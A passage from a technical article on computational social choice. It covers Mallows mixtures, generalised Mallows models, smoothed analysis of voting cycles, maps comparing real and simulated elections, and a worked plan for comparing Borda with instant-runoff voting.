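A single Mallows model can't describe an electorate with opposing camps. A Mallows mixture can, because each camp i has its own reference order, its own dispersion φᵢ and its own share wᵢ of the voters. Each voter lands in a camp at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and then draws a ranking from that camp's model. A ranking v therefore has probability

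P(v) = w₁P₁(v) + w₂P₂(v) + …

where Pᵢ is the single-reference formula for camp i. Boehmer and colleagues found that researchers use mixtures less often than the single model.

### Two opposed camps

Suppose half the voters have the reference order a > b > c and the other half have c > b > a, both with φ = 0.5.

| Ranking | First camp | Second camp | Whole electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 8/21 | 1/21 | 3/14 |
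| a > c > b | 4/21 | 2/21 | 1/7 |
| b > a > c | 4/21 | 2/21 | 1/7 |
| b > c > a | 2/21 | 4/21 | 1/7 |
| c > a > b | 2/21 | 4/21 | 1/7 |
| c > b > a | 1/21 | 8/21 | 3/14 |

Every ranking is as likely as its reverse, so every pair of candidates is tied in the population. Candidate b is in the middle of 3/7 of the rankings, and a and c are each in the middle of 2/7. The correlations between the pairwise margins are therefore −1/7, −3/7 and −3/7, and the arcsine formula gives a cycle rate of 8.6 percent in a very large electorate, compared with 8.8 percent under impartial culture (IC).

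The voting rules behave less like they do under impartial culture. Candidates a and c each get 36 percent of first-place votes, and b gets 29 percent. In a large electorate, plurality therefore never elects b, and instant-runoff voting eliminates b first, yet b is the Condorcet winner in 27 percent of these elections.

If the first camp grows to 51 percent, 50.3 percent of all voters prefer a to b, 50.3 percent prefer b to c and 50.5 percent prefer a to c. The cycle rate is still about 8 percent with 1,001 voters, but it falls to 5 percent with 10,001 and 0.03 percent with 100,001. A slight lean in the whole electorate is enough to remove almost all cycles, but only when there are many voters. For a to beat b 99 percent of the time, this electorate needs about 122,000 voters, compared with about 45 if the first camp voted alone.

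If voters are equally likely to belong to either camp, cycles remain common even when most voters hold their own camp's reference order. How often they occur also depends on whether the simulation assigns each voter to a camp at random, as in the definition above, or puts exactly half of the voters in each.

| φ in both camps | Voters who hold their camp's reference order | Cycle rate, random assignment | Cycle rate, exactly half in each camp |
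|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 5.5% | 17.2% |

Random assignment usually leaves one camp slightly larger, by about √n voters. The extra voters push all three contests towards their own reference order, which contains no cycle. An exact split removes this push. The three results then become more nearly independent as φ falls, and three independent results would form a cycle 25 percent of the time. These rates can exceed 8.8 percent without contradicting the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, which assumes that all voters draw from the same distribution. That assumption fails once the program fixes the size of each camp.

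*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tests a method for ranking online comments using two camps with opposite reference orders. It runs 1,000 simulations for each tested value of φ between 0.1 and 1.

### When one camp is more united than the other

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections*, define a more general mixture of an order and its reverse, in which the camps can differ in size and dispersion. A small, united camp can then outweigh a large, divided one. The population can even have a majority cycle, although neither camp has one:

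| | Prefer a to b | Prefer b to c | Prefer a to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of voters: a > b > c, φ = 0.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% |
| 84% of voters: c > b > a, φ = 0.8 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 40.8% |
| Whole electorate | 50.7% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and with 100,001 voters practically every election has a cycle. The cycle arises because dispersion affects the three contests differently. The lead between a and c is only 1.3 times the lead between a and b in the united camp, but about 1.7 times in the divided camp. The small, united camp can therefore win both contests between neighbours and still lose the one between a and c, which happens when its share is between 14.3 and 17.3 percent. Below that range the large camp's order prevails, and above it the small camp's does. So a lean removes cycles only if the leans on the different pairs form one order.

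### Three camps and three winners

The nine-voter profile from the first section, in which plurality, instant-runoff and Borda elected three different candidates, can serve as a mixture too. We give a > b > c a share of 4/9, c > b > a a share of 3/9 and b > c > a a share of 2/9, with the same φ in each camp. The expected first places are then proportional to:

- 4 + 5φ² for a;
- 2 + 7φ for b;
- 3 + 2φ + 4φ² for c.

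Candidate b is the Condorcet winner in the population at any φ below 1, and also has the highest expected Borda score. In a large electorate, the winners are:

| φ in each camp | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda and the Condorcet extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | a | c | b |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | a | b | b |
| 0.4 to 1 | b | b | b |

With one reference order, a large electorate elects the same candidate under all these rules. With these camps, the rules disagree however large the electorate is, unless voters depart often enough from their camp's order. Random departures help b because b is second in the two largest camps' orders, so many of their voters end up ranking b first.

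### A separate dispersion for each step

Voters may share a reference order but agree on some parts of it more than others. Fligner and Verducci's generalised Mallows model (1986) allows for this by replacing the single φ with one dispersion for each insertion step. For each candidate j in the reference order, let Vⱼ be the number of candidates below j in that order whom the voter ranks above j. As *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models* (2012) explains, these counts determine the whole ranking, and each can take any of its values whatever the others are. The probability of a ranking is

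P(v) = φ₁^(V₁) × φ₂^(V₂) × … × φₘ₋₁^(Vₘ₋₁) / Z

where Z is the product of the sums 1 + φⱼ + … + φⱼ^(m−j). *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (2012) gives the same formula with rates in place of the φⱼ. The counts add up to the swap distance, so if all the dispersions are equal, we are back to the ordinary Mallows model.

To draw a vote, we build the ranking from the bottom of the reference order. Take a > b > c, with a dispersion of 0.2 for a and 0.9 for b:

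1. Put c on the list.
2. Insert b above c with weight 1 or below c with weight 0.9.
3. Insert a at the top with weight 1, one place down with weight 0.2, or two places down with weight 0.04.

These voters mostly agree that a is best but hardly agree about b and c. The ordinary model with φ = 0.2 puts a first equally often:

| Ranking | Generalised, 0.2 for a and 0.9 for b | Ordinary, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
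| a > b > c | 42.4% | 67.2% |
| a > c > b | 38.2% | 13.4% |
| b > a > c | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| c > a > b | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| b > c > a | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| c > b > a | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Voters who put a first | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Voters who prefer b to c | 52.6% | 83.3% |

A small committee would be enough to elect candidate a, but it would take about 1,950 voters for b to beat c 99 percent of the time. Testing who wins could therefore give a very different impression of the same electorate than testing whether a rule recovers the whole order.

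The direction of insertion matters when the dispersions differ. If we started with a and inserted c last, a high dispersion for c could put c at the top of the list, and voters would no longer agree on their favourite.

The generalised model also no longer guarantees that the first candidate in the reference order is the Condorcet winner in a large electorate, which the earlier results relied on. If we swap the two dispersions, so that a has 0.9 and b has 0.2, the reference order a > b > c is still the most common ranking, at 31 percent, but 58 percent of voters now prefer b to a. In a large electorate, b is then the Condorcet winner. A simulation that counts the top candidate of the reference order as the correct winner would mark every Condorcet extension as wrong.

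### An adversary who chooses each voter's distribution

In a mixture, the researcher has to decide how large the camps are. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, instead considers the worst possible combination of voters. The approach adapts Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis of algorithms, which measures how slowly an algorithm runs on the worst input after a little random noise. For voters, it works as follows:

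1. The researcher fixes a permitted set of distributions over rankings.
2. An adversary who wants a cycle assigns each voter a distribution from this set. Different voters can have different ones.
3. Each voter independently draws a ranking from the assigned distribution. This is the noise that nature adds.

The adversary can coordinate the voters' distributions but can't control the draws. Xia calls the result a "worst average-case" analysis.

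Xia proves that, as voters are added, the risk of a cycle under the worst assignment either falls exponentially or doesn't vanish. Which one happens depends on the weighted averages of the permitted distributions, because the vote shares in a large electorate come close to the average of its voters' distributions. If no weighted average contains a circle of candidates in which each beats or ties the next, the risk falls exponentially. If some average does, the adversary can keep the risk above a fixed positive level in arbitrarily large electorates. The theorem assumes that every permitted distribution gives every ranking at least some minimum positive probability.

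Mallows distributions fit this framework if φ has a lower limit above 0. In Xia's example, the permitted set contains every reference order and every φ from that limit up to 1. It includes IC, so cycles can persist. Removing φ = 1 doesn't help, because the adversary can still give half of the voters one reference order and the other half its reverse, which ties every pair. What matters is which reference orders are permitted. With φ fixed at 0.5 and three candidates:

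| Permitted reference orders | A bad assignment | Cycle rate in a very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | none | 0 |
| a > b > c and a > c > b | none | 0 |
| a > b > c and c > b > a | half of the voters each | 10.1% |
| a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b | a third of the voters each | 100% |

In the second row, voters can disagree completely about b and c, but in every permitted distribution a majority prefers a to each of them, so no average of these distributions contains a cycle. In the last row, 52.4 percent of voters prefer a to b, the same share prefers b to c, and the same share prefers c to a. This majority cycle occurs at any φ below 1, so agreement within the three camps can't remove it.

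A guarantee against the worst assignment is valuable because it holds for every electorate in the permitted set. A result showing only that some assignment produces cycles is much weaker evidence about actual elections, because no adversary arranges real voters.

Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, start from an arbitrary profile and add the same kind of noise to every ballot. With Mallows noise, each voter's original ranking is that voter's reference order. They prove that when the noise is small, cycles in the original profile persist with high probability, as do cases where plurality or Borda fails to elect a Condorcet winner. In the three-camp example, plurality continues to fail in this way until φ reaches 0.4.

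Failures that depend on a near tie usually disappear as the electorate grows. For instance, a coalition whose size grows more slowly than √n can almost never change the winner in a large electorate, whatever the original profile. But under Mallows noise, the number of voters needed can be enormous. Suppose all voters originally rank a and b in the top two places under the veto rule. The two candidates stay tied with no last places until someone ranks one of them last. With ten candidates and φ = 0.2, the chance that a given ballot does so is less than 1 in 390,000. Flanigan and colleagues show that plurality and Borda need far fewer voters to break ties, because small changes to the ballots affect their scores more readily.

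### The cost of a richer model

A mixture of five camps needs five reference orders, five dispersions and four independent shares, and the results can depend on any of them. In *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues used five camps for elections with only ten voters. Boehmer and colleagues' database of experiments lists the study's parameter choice as unclear, so a reader can't tell how far the camps disagreed.

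The generalised model needs m − 1 dispersions. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) calls this "in many cases too flexible". *Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* (2019) offers a compromise in which groups of candidates share a dispersion.

Estimating the parameters from real votes is also harder. Awasthi and colleagues point out that head-to-head comparisons can't identify two equal camps with opposite reference orders and the same dispersion, however many voters answer, because every comparison splits evenly, as it does under IC. Answers that rank more than two candidates solve this problem, and their method for two camps uses voters' top three choices. They also gave the first proof that full rankings determine the parameters of a two-camp mixture.

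The number of votes needed to learn the camps can grow rapidly with the number of camps. Liu and Moitra prove that learning k camps to within an error of μ can require at least (1/μ)^(2k−1) votes. For an error of 0.1, this means 1,000 votes with two camps and a billion with five. The bound comes from mixtures designed to be hard to tell apart, so clearly separated camps can be much easier to find. With enough camps, no number of votes is sufficient. For example, if every possible reference order has an equally large camp, the votes follow IC at any shared φ, so φ can't be estimated from them.

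Researchers who only want to find the camps in a set of ballots can do so without the Mallows formula. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) groups ballots by their distance from one another, without assuming any particular distribution. To generate new voters, a simulation would still need a model of how people vote within each group.

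## Do real elections look like Mallows elections, and how should a simulation be set up?

In most of the real elections researchers have examined, candidates take first place, second place and so on about as often as they would in some Mallows electorate. The evidence comes from maps of elections, which represent each election as a point and place similar elections close together. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) combines the 2020 paper that introduced these maps with a 2021 paper that added reference points and real elections. The match is only in how often candidates take each place, and electorates that match in this way can still elect very different winners.

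### Comparing unrelated elections

A city council election and a figure skating competition have no candidates or voters in common, so a measure of similarity has to ignore names. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2026), in *How Similar Are Two Elections?*, define such a measure for elections with equal numbers of candidates and equal numbers of voters. Their isomorphic swap distance is the smallest total swap distance between paired ballots, over all ways of renaming one election's candidates to match the other's and pairing up the voters.

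Suppose one committee votes a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b, and another votes y > x > z, x > y > z and z > x > y. If we rename a, b and c as x, y and z, the two committees have the same three ballots, so the distance between them is 0.

Finding the best renaming and pairing is NP-hard. A map of elections with only 10 candidates and 50 voters took several weeks on a powerful computing cluster. Szufa and colleagues therefore mostly use the positionwise distance, which compares only how often each candidate takes each position. For the nine-voter profile from the first section, these shares are:

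| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4/9 | 0 | 5/9 |
| b | 2/9 | 7/9 | 0 |
| c | 3/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

To compare this table with another election's, we match each candidate in one election with a candidate in the other, then move shares of the votes between places until the tables agree. Each move counts as the share moved times the number of places it moves. The distance is the smallest possible total across all matchings, divided by the largest value that this smallest total can take, (m² − 1)/3.

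Three extreme electorates act as reference points:

- identity, where all voters hold the same ranking;
- uniformity, where every ranking is equally common;
- antagonism, where half of the voters hold one ranking and the other half its reverse.

Under antagonism, two of the three candidates each come first in half the votes and last in the other half, and the third is always in the middle. The work needed to turn our table into that one is 1/9 for a, 2/9 for b and 2/9 for c. Dividing the total of 5/9 by 8/3 gives a distance of 0.21. The profile is 0.33 from uniformity and 0.83 from identity. It is closest to antagonism because four voters hold a > b > c and three hold the exact reverse.

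With many candidates, identity is at distance 1 from uniformity and 0.75 from antagonism, and uniformity and antagonism are 0.5 apart. On a map based on the isomorphic swap distance, *Map of Elections* describes the three as the corners of an almost equilateral triangle that roughly encloses all other elections.

An algorithm then arranges the points on a plane so that the gaps between them match the calculated distances as well as possible, though a plane can't match all of them. In one map from Boehmer and colleagues' *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections*, the gap between a left–right culture and the nearest Mallows culture is almost eight times too small. Anyone who relies on two points being close should check the calculated distance.

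### Where the artificial cultures fall

Impartial culture (IC) elections are near uniformity but not exactly at it, because a limited number of votes are never spread perfectly evenly. With 10 candidates and 100 voters, their average distance from uniformity is 0.09. Mallows elections form a path from identity to uniformity, and those with a normalised dispersion (norm-φ) of 0.5 are near the middle.

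In the urn model, the urn starts with one copy of each of the m! rankings. Each voter draws a ranking and returns it with α × m! extra copies, where α (alpha) is the contagion parameter. The model is IC at α = 0 and impartial anonymous culture (IAC) at α = 1/m!. As α grows without limit, the voters become unanimous.

Unlike the Mallows model, the urn model produces blocs of voters with identical ballots, and the blocs' rankings are unrelated to one another. With many candidates, two urn voters submit the same ranking with probability close to α/(1 + α), which is one in six at α = 0.2. Two Mallows voters with ten candidates and norm-φ = 0.5 usually submit similar rankings, but only about one pair in 100,000 submits identical ones.

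In the earlier spatial model, voters prefer nearer candidates in a square. Euclidean models extend this to a line or a cube with any number of dimensions. Suppose candidates a, b and c are at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 on a line. No voter ranks b last, because nobody can be closer to both a and c than to b. This rules out two of the six rankings and, with an odd number of voters, majority cycles. By contrast, a Mallows culture with φ above 0 gives every ranking some probability.

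On the positionwise map, Boehmer and colleagues found that elections on a line are relatively close to antagonism. Elections in a square or cube are closer to a fourth reference point, stratification, where voters agree on which half of the candidates is better but on nothing else.

### Where real elections fall

In the same 2021 paper, Boehmer and colleagues placed 165 real elections on the map, 15 from each of eleven datasets. The political datasets cover city council elections in Glasgow and Aspen, elections in two Irish constituencies, and elections held by trade unions and professional bodies. In the sports datasets, each stage, lap or judge counts as a voter. In the survey datasets, people ranked kinds of sushi, T-shirt designs, or cities by population and cost of living.

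Most of these elections, including all the political ones, fall in one region of the map, closer to uniformity than to identity. None is near antagonism, and nearly all are near some Mallows elections. The city survey is practically indistinguishable from IC. To find the dispersion that best represents each group, the researchers generated Mallows elections at many values and chose the one with the smallest average distance from the real elections. As norm-φ, the results are:

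| Group | Best single norm-φ | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Political elections | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Surveys | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Sports | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| All 165 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Political elections resemble one another enough for a single value to describe them fairly well. Sports vary much more, which is clearer when each election gets its own value. In *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections*, Boehmer and colleagues did this for all 165 and listed seven as illustrations:

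| Election | Best norm-φ | Distance from that Mallows culture |
|---|---|---|
| Irish constituency | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Aspen city council | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Survey about cities | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Speed skating | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Figure skating, first example | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Figure skating, second example | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Figure skating, third example | 0.44 | 0.32 |

With a separate norm-φ for each election, the average distance falls to 0.14. Sampling noise could explain much of this distance, since elections drawn from IC are themselves an average of 0.09 away from IC. Noise can't explain the results for the last two skating competitions, which none of the models in the study fits well. It is also smaller when voters agree more, so for most sports the comparison with 0.09 makes the Mallows model seem to fit better than it does.

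The 165 elections provide less independent evidence than 165 separate elections would. Boehmer and colleagues used only elections with at least ten candidates, which left one from Aspen, one sushi survey and one T-shirt survey. They drew 15 elections from each of these by repeatedly sampling 100 ballots. Many original ballots were also incomplete. They filled in each one a place at a time, copying the next choice from another ballot with the same candidates at the top, and then kept only the ten candidates with the highest Borda scores. These steps could make an election look more or less orderly than it was.

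### What the positions leave out

Very different cultures can have the same positionwise table. For example, suppose there are four candidates, with a and b in one party and c and d in another. Each voter tosses one coin for which party goes on top and one more for the order within each party. Every candidate then takes every position a quarter of the time, as under IC. The same is true in Sauermann's circular culture, where the voters' rankings follow one circle from four different starting points.

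| Culture, four candidates | Each candidate in each position | No Condorcet winner, very large odd electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | 25% | 0% |
| IC | 25% | 17.5% |
| Circular culture | 25% | almost 100% |

In the two-party culture, one majority decides between the parties and another decides between the winning party's two candidates, so there is always a Condorcet winner. A positionwise map would still place large electorates from all three cultures at the same point. This limitation is serious for instant-runoff voting and Condorcet extensions, but it matters little for rules that award points by position, because they use only the positionwise table.

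Left–right structure can disappear in the same way. Boehmer and colleagues also fitted two models in which each voter starts from a ranking consistent with a left–right order of the candidates, then departs from it as a Mallows voter would. One model, based on work by Toby Walsh, makes all such starting rankings equally likely. The other, based on work by Vincent Conitzer, picks a favourite at random, then repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to add the next candidate to the left or the right.

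The ordinary Mallows model was the closest for 145 of the 165 elections, but Walsh's version was on average only 0.03 further away than the best model for each election. The city survey is 0.06 away from all three models, with a norm-φ of 0.93 for Mallows, 0.69 for Walsh and 0.63 for Conitzer, so we can't tell from its positions whether its voters were nearly random or had moderately noisy left–right preferences.

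The evidence against opposed camps is stronger. Allowing a second camp with the reverse reference order reduced the average distance by only about 0.02, and in most elections the second camp's share was close to zero. This is evidence against camps that disagree about everything, but it doesn't rule out parties like those in the four-candidate example, whose effects on the positions cancel out.

We can also check the fitted model against the size of real leads. With ten candidates, a norm-φ of 0.75 corresponds to φ = 0.83, and the first candidate in the reference order leads the second by an average of 9 percentage points. With 10,000 voters, this lead has a standard deviation of only one point, so practically no large election would be close. Real contests can be much closer, like the two-point lead in the German survey from 1976. This problem couldn't be seen in the map data, because in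 a sample of 100 ballots the lead has a standard deviation of 10 points.

### A newer way to measure similarity

*Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* replaces positions with three features of the ballots. Agreement is the average head-to-head margin, as a share of the voters. Polarisation measures how much better two representative ballots summarise the electorate than one does. Diversity measures how far voters remain from the nearest of up to five representative ballots. These features separate the three cultures in the four-candidate example:

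| Culture, four candidates | Agreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | 0 | 0.67 |
| IC | 0 | 0.39 |
| Circular culture | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The method also works on incomplete ballots and elections of different sizes, so the resulting map uses PrefLib elections as they are, with 3 to about 2,600 candidates and 4 to about 64,000 voters. Most of them fall among three kinds of artificial elections:

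- Mallows elections with norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7;
- urn elections with α between 0.2 and 0.5, or up to 2 to include large blocs of identical ballots;
- Euclidean elections in 2 to 10 dimensions.

This result supports part of the 2021 finding. The area near antagonism is still empty, and sports elections are again closer to identity. But the Mallows model no longer looks like the only good choice, and the urn model, which Boehmer and colleagues found far from most real elections, now looks realistic. One area of the map contains many real elections and no artificial ones, so some common kinds of electorate still lack a suitable culture.

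The new range for norm-φ also lies below the 0.75 fitted to political elections, probably in part because the two methods treat unranked candidates differently. If a voter ranks only three of ten candidates, the new method counts the other seven as tied, so an electorate that leaves the same candidates unranked seems to agree about them. The positionwise distance instead treats the missing places as random, which makes the electorate look closer to uniformity. The ballot doesn't show what the voter thought of those seven candidates, so a dispersion fitted to incomplete ballots depends partly on which assumption is used.

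Two elections a small swap distance apart can still have different winners, because the result depends on which candidates move as well as how many swaps there are. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* measures how many swaps turn an election into one with a particular hierarchical structure. In the "caterpillar" version, voters go through the candidates in a fixed sequence and place each one either above or below all those still to come. The elections on the map need relatively few swaps to fit this pattern, but those swaps often affect the winner more than the larger number needed to fit a balanced structure, like the two-party example.

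### What researchers use now

The 2025 version of the *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* covers 140 conference papers with experiments on ranked ballots. Boehmer and colleagues recorded where each paper's votes came from:

| Source of votes | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| IC | 55% |
| Mallows, including mixtures | 30% |
| Euclidean models | 23.6% |
| Urn model | 15.7% |
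| IC and nothing else | 15.7% |
| Real elections and nothing else | 14.3% |

A paper can use several sources, so the shares overlap. In recent years, more papers have combined sources, which makes their results less dependent on one assumption. If the 22 papers that rely on IC alone draw conclusions about real voters, those conclusions are hard to defend, because IC can reverse the order of the rules being compared.

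Elections with few voters and many candidates often represent experts or search engines whose rankings a researcher wants to combine into one objective order. The Mallows model would suit this purpose. Oddly, papers with elections of this size seldom use it and use IC even more often than other papers do, according to the *Guide*. IC votes contain no information about a true order, so these simulations can measure an algorithm's speed but not its accuracy.

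IC is still worth including in nearly every experiment as a baseline with no parameters to set. The Mallows and urn models both reduce to IC at one end of their parameter ranges, and exact results for IC can be used to check a program.

Boehmer and colleagues recommend adding real data, the normalised Mallows model, urn elections with a small α, and Euclidean elections, preferably in several dimensions. More restricted cultures, such as left–right ones, can show effects that do not appear in the others. Boehmer and colleagues also suggest plotting the swap distances between the ballots of a single generated election to see blocs and camps before applying any voting rule.

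### A worked comparison of two rules

Suppose a professional society has 101 voting members and usually five candidates for president. It wants to know whether Borda or instant-runoff voting more often elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

1. Set the size from the application. Here m = 5 and n = 101. The *Guide* classes elections with 30 to 2,000 voters and up to 30 candidates as typical of institutions, while political elections have at least 2,000 voters and up to 20 candidates. Results for one size may not hold for the other.

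2. Spread norm-φ evenly from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and convert each value to φ for five candidates. Draw 10,000 profiles at each value, with a new reference order for every profile. At 0 both rules must elect the same candidate, and at 1 the culture is IC.

3. Check the program under IC. With nine voters and five candidates, 77.6 percent of profiles should have a Condorcet winner. A clear departure from this figure means that the sampling or the counting is wrong.

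4. Apply both rules to the same profiles. If the profiles contain a Condorcet winner whom only Borda elects in 150 cases and one whom only instant-runoff elects in 250, the rules differ by one percentage point of all profiles, with a standard error of only 0.2 points. Separate sets of profiles would add sampling noise to the comparison.

5. Add cultures in which voters agree in other ways. A square and a five-dimensional cube would cover two Euclidean cases, and α = 0.2 and 0.5 would cover two urn cases.

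6. Run both rules on real ballots from similar organisations. State how many separate elections there are, and repeat the analysis with a different treatment of incomplete ballots.

Before running all this, it is worth checking where the Mallows elections can tell the rules apart. The earlier formula gives the chance that the first candidate in the reference order beats the second:

| norm-φ, five candidates | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
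|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 0.98 | 55% | 65% | 89% |
| 1 (IC) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 101 voters, several of the evenly spaced values give uncertain contests. With 10,001 voters, only IC does, so the researcher should add values such as 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. These show how the rules behave in close Mallows elections, but they are well above the 0.75 fitted to political elections. Euclidean and real data are therefore more informative about close political contests than a Mallows simulation at the fitted value.

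The society should report the difference between the rules at each norm-φ, alongside the results for the other cultures and the real elections. Suppose instant-runoff elects the Condorcet winner more often by 4 points at norm-φ = 0.9 and less often by 4 points at 0.7. An average over the two values would show no difference, although the choice of rule matters in both electorates. If the better rule also differs between the Euclidean and real elections, the society needs to find out which of these its own members' votes resemble. Its past ballots are a better guide to that than the dispersion fitted to someone else's election.
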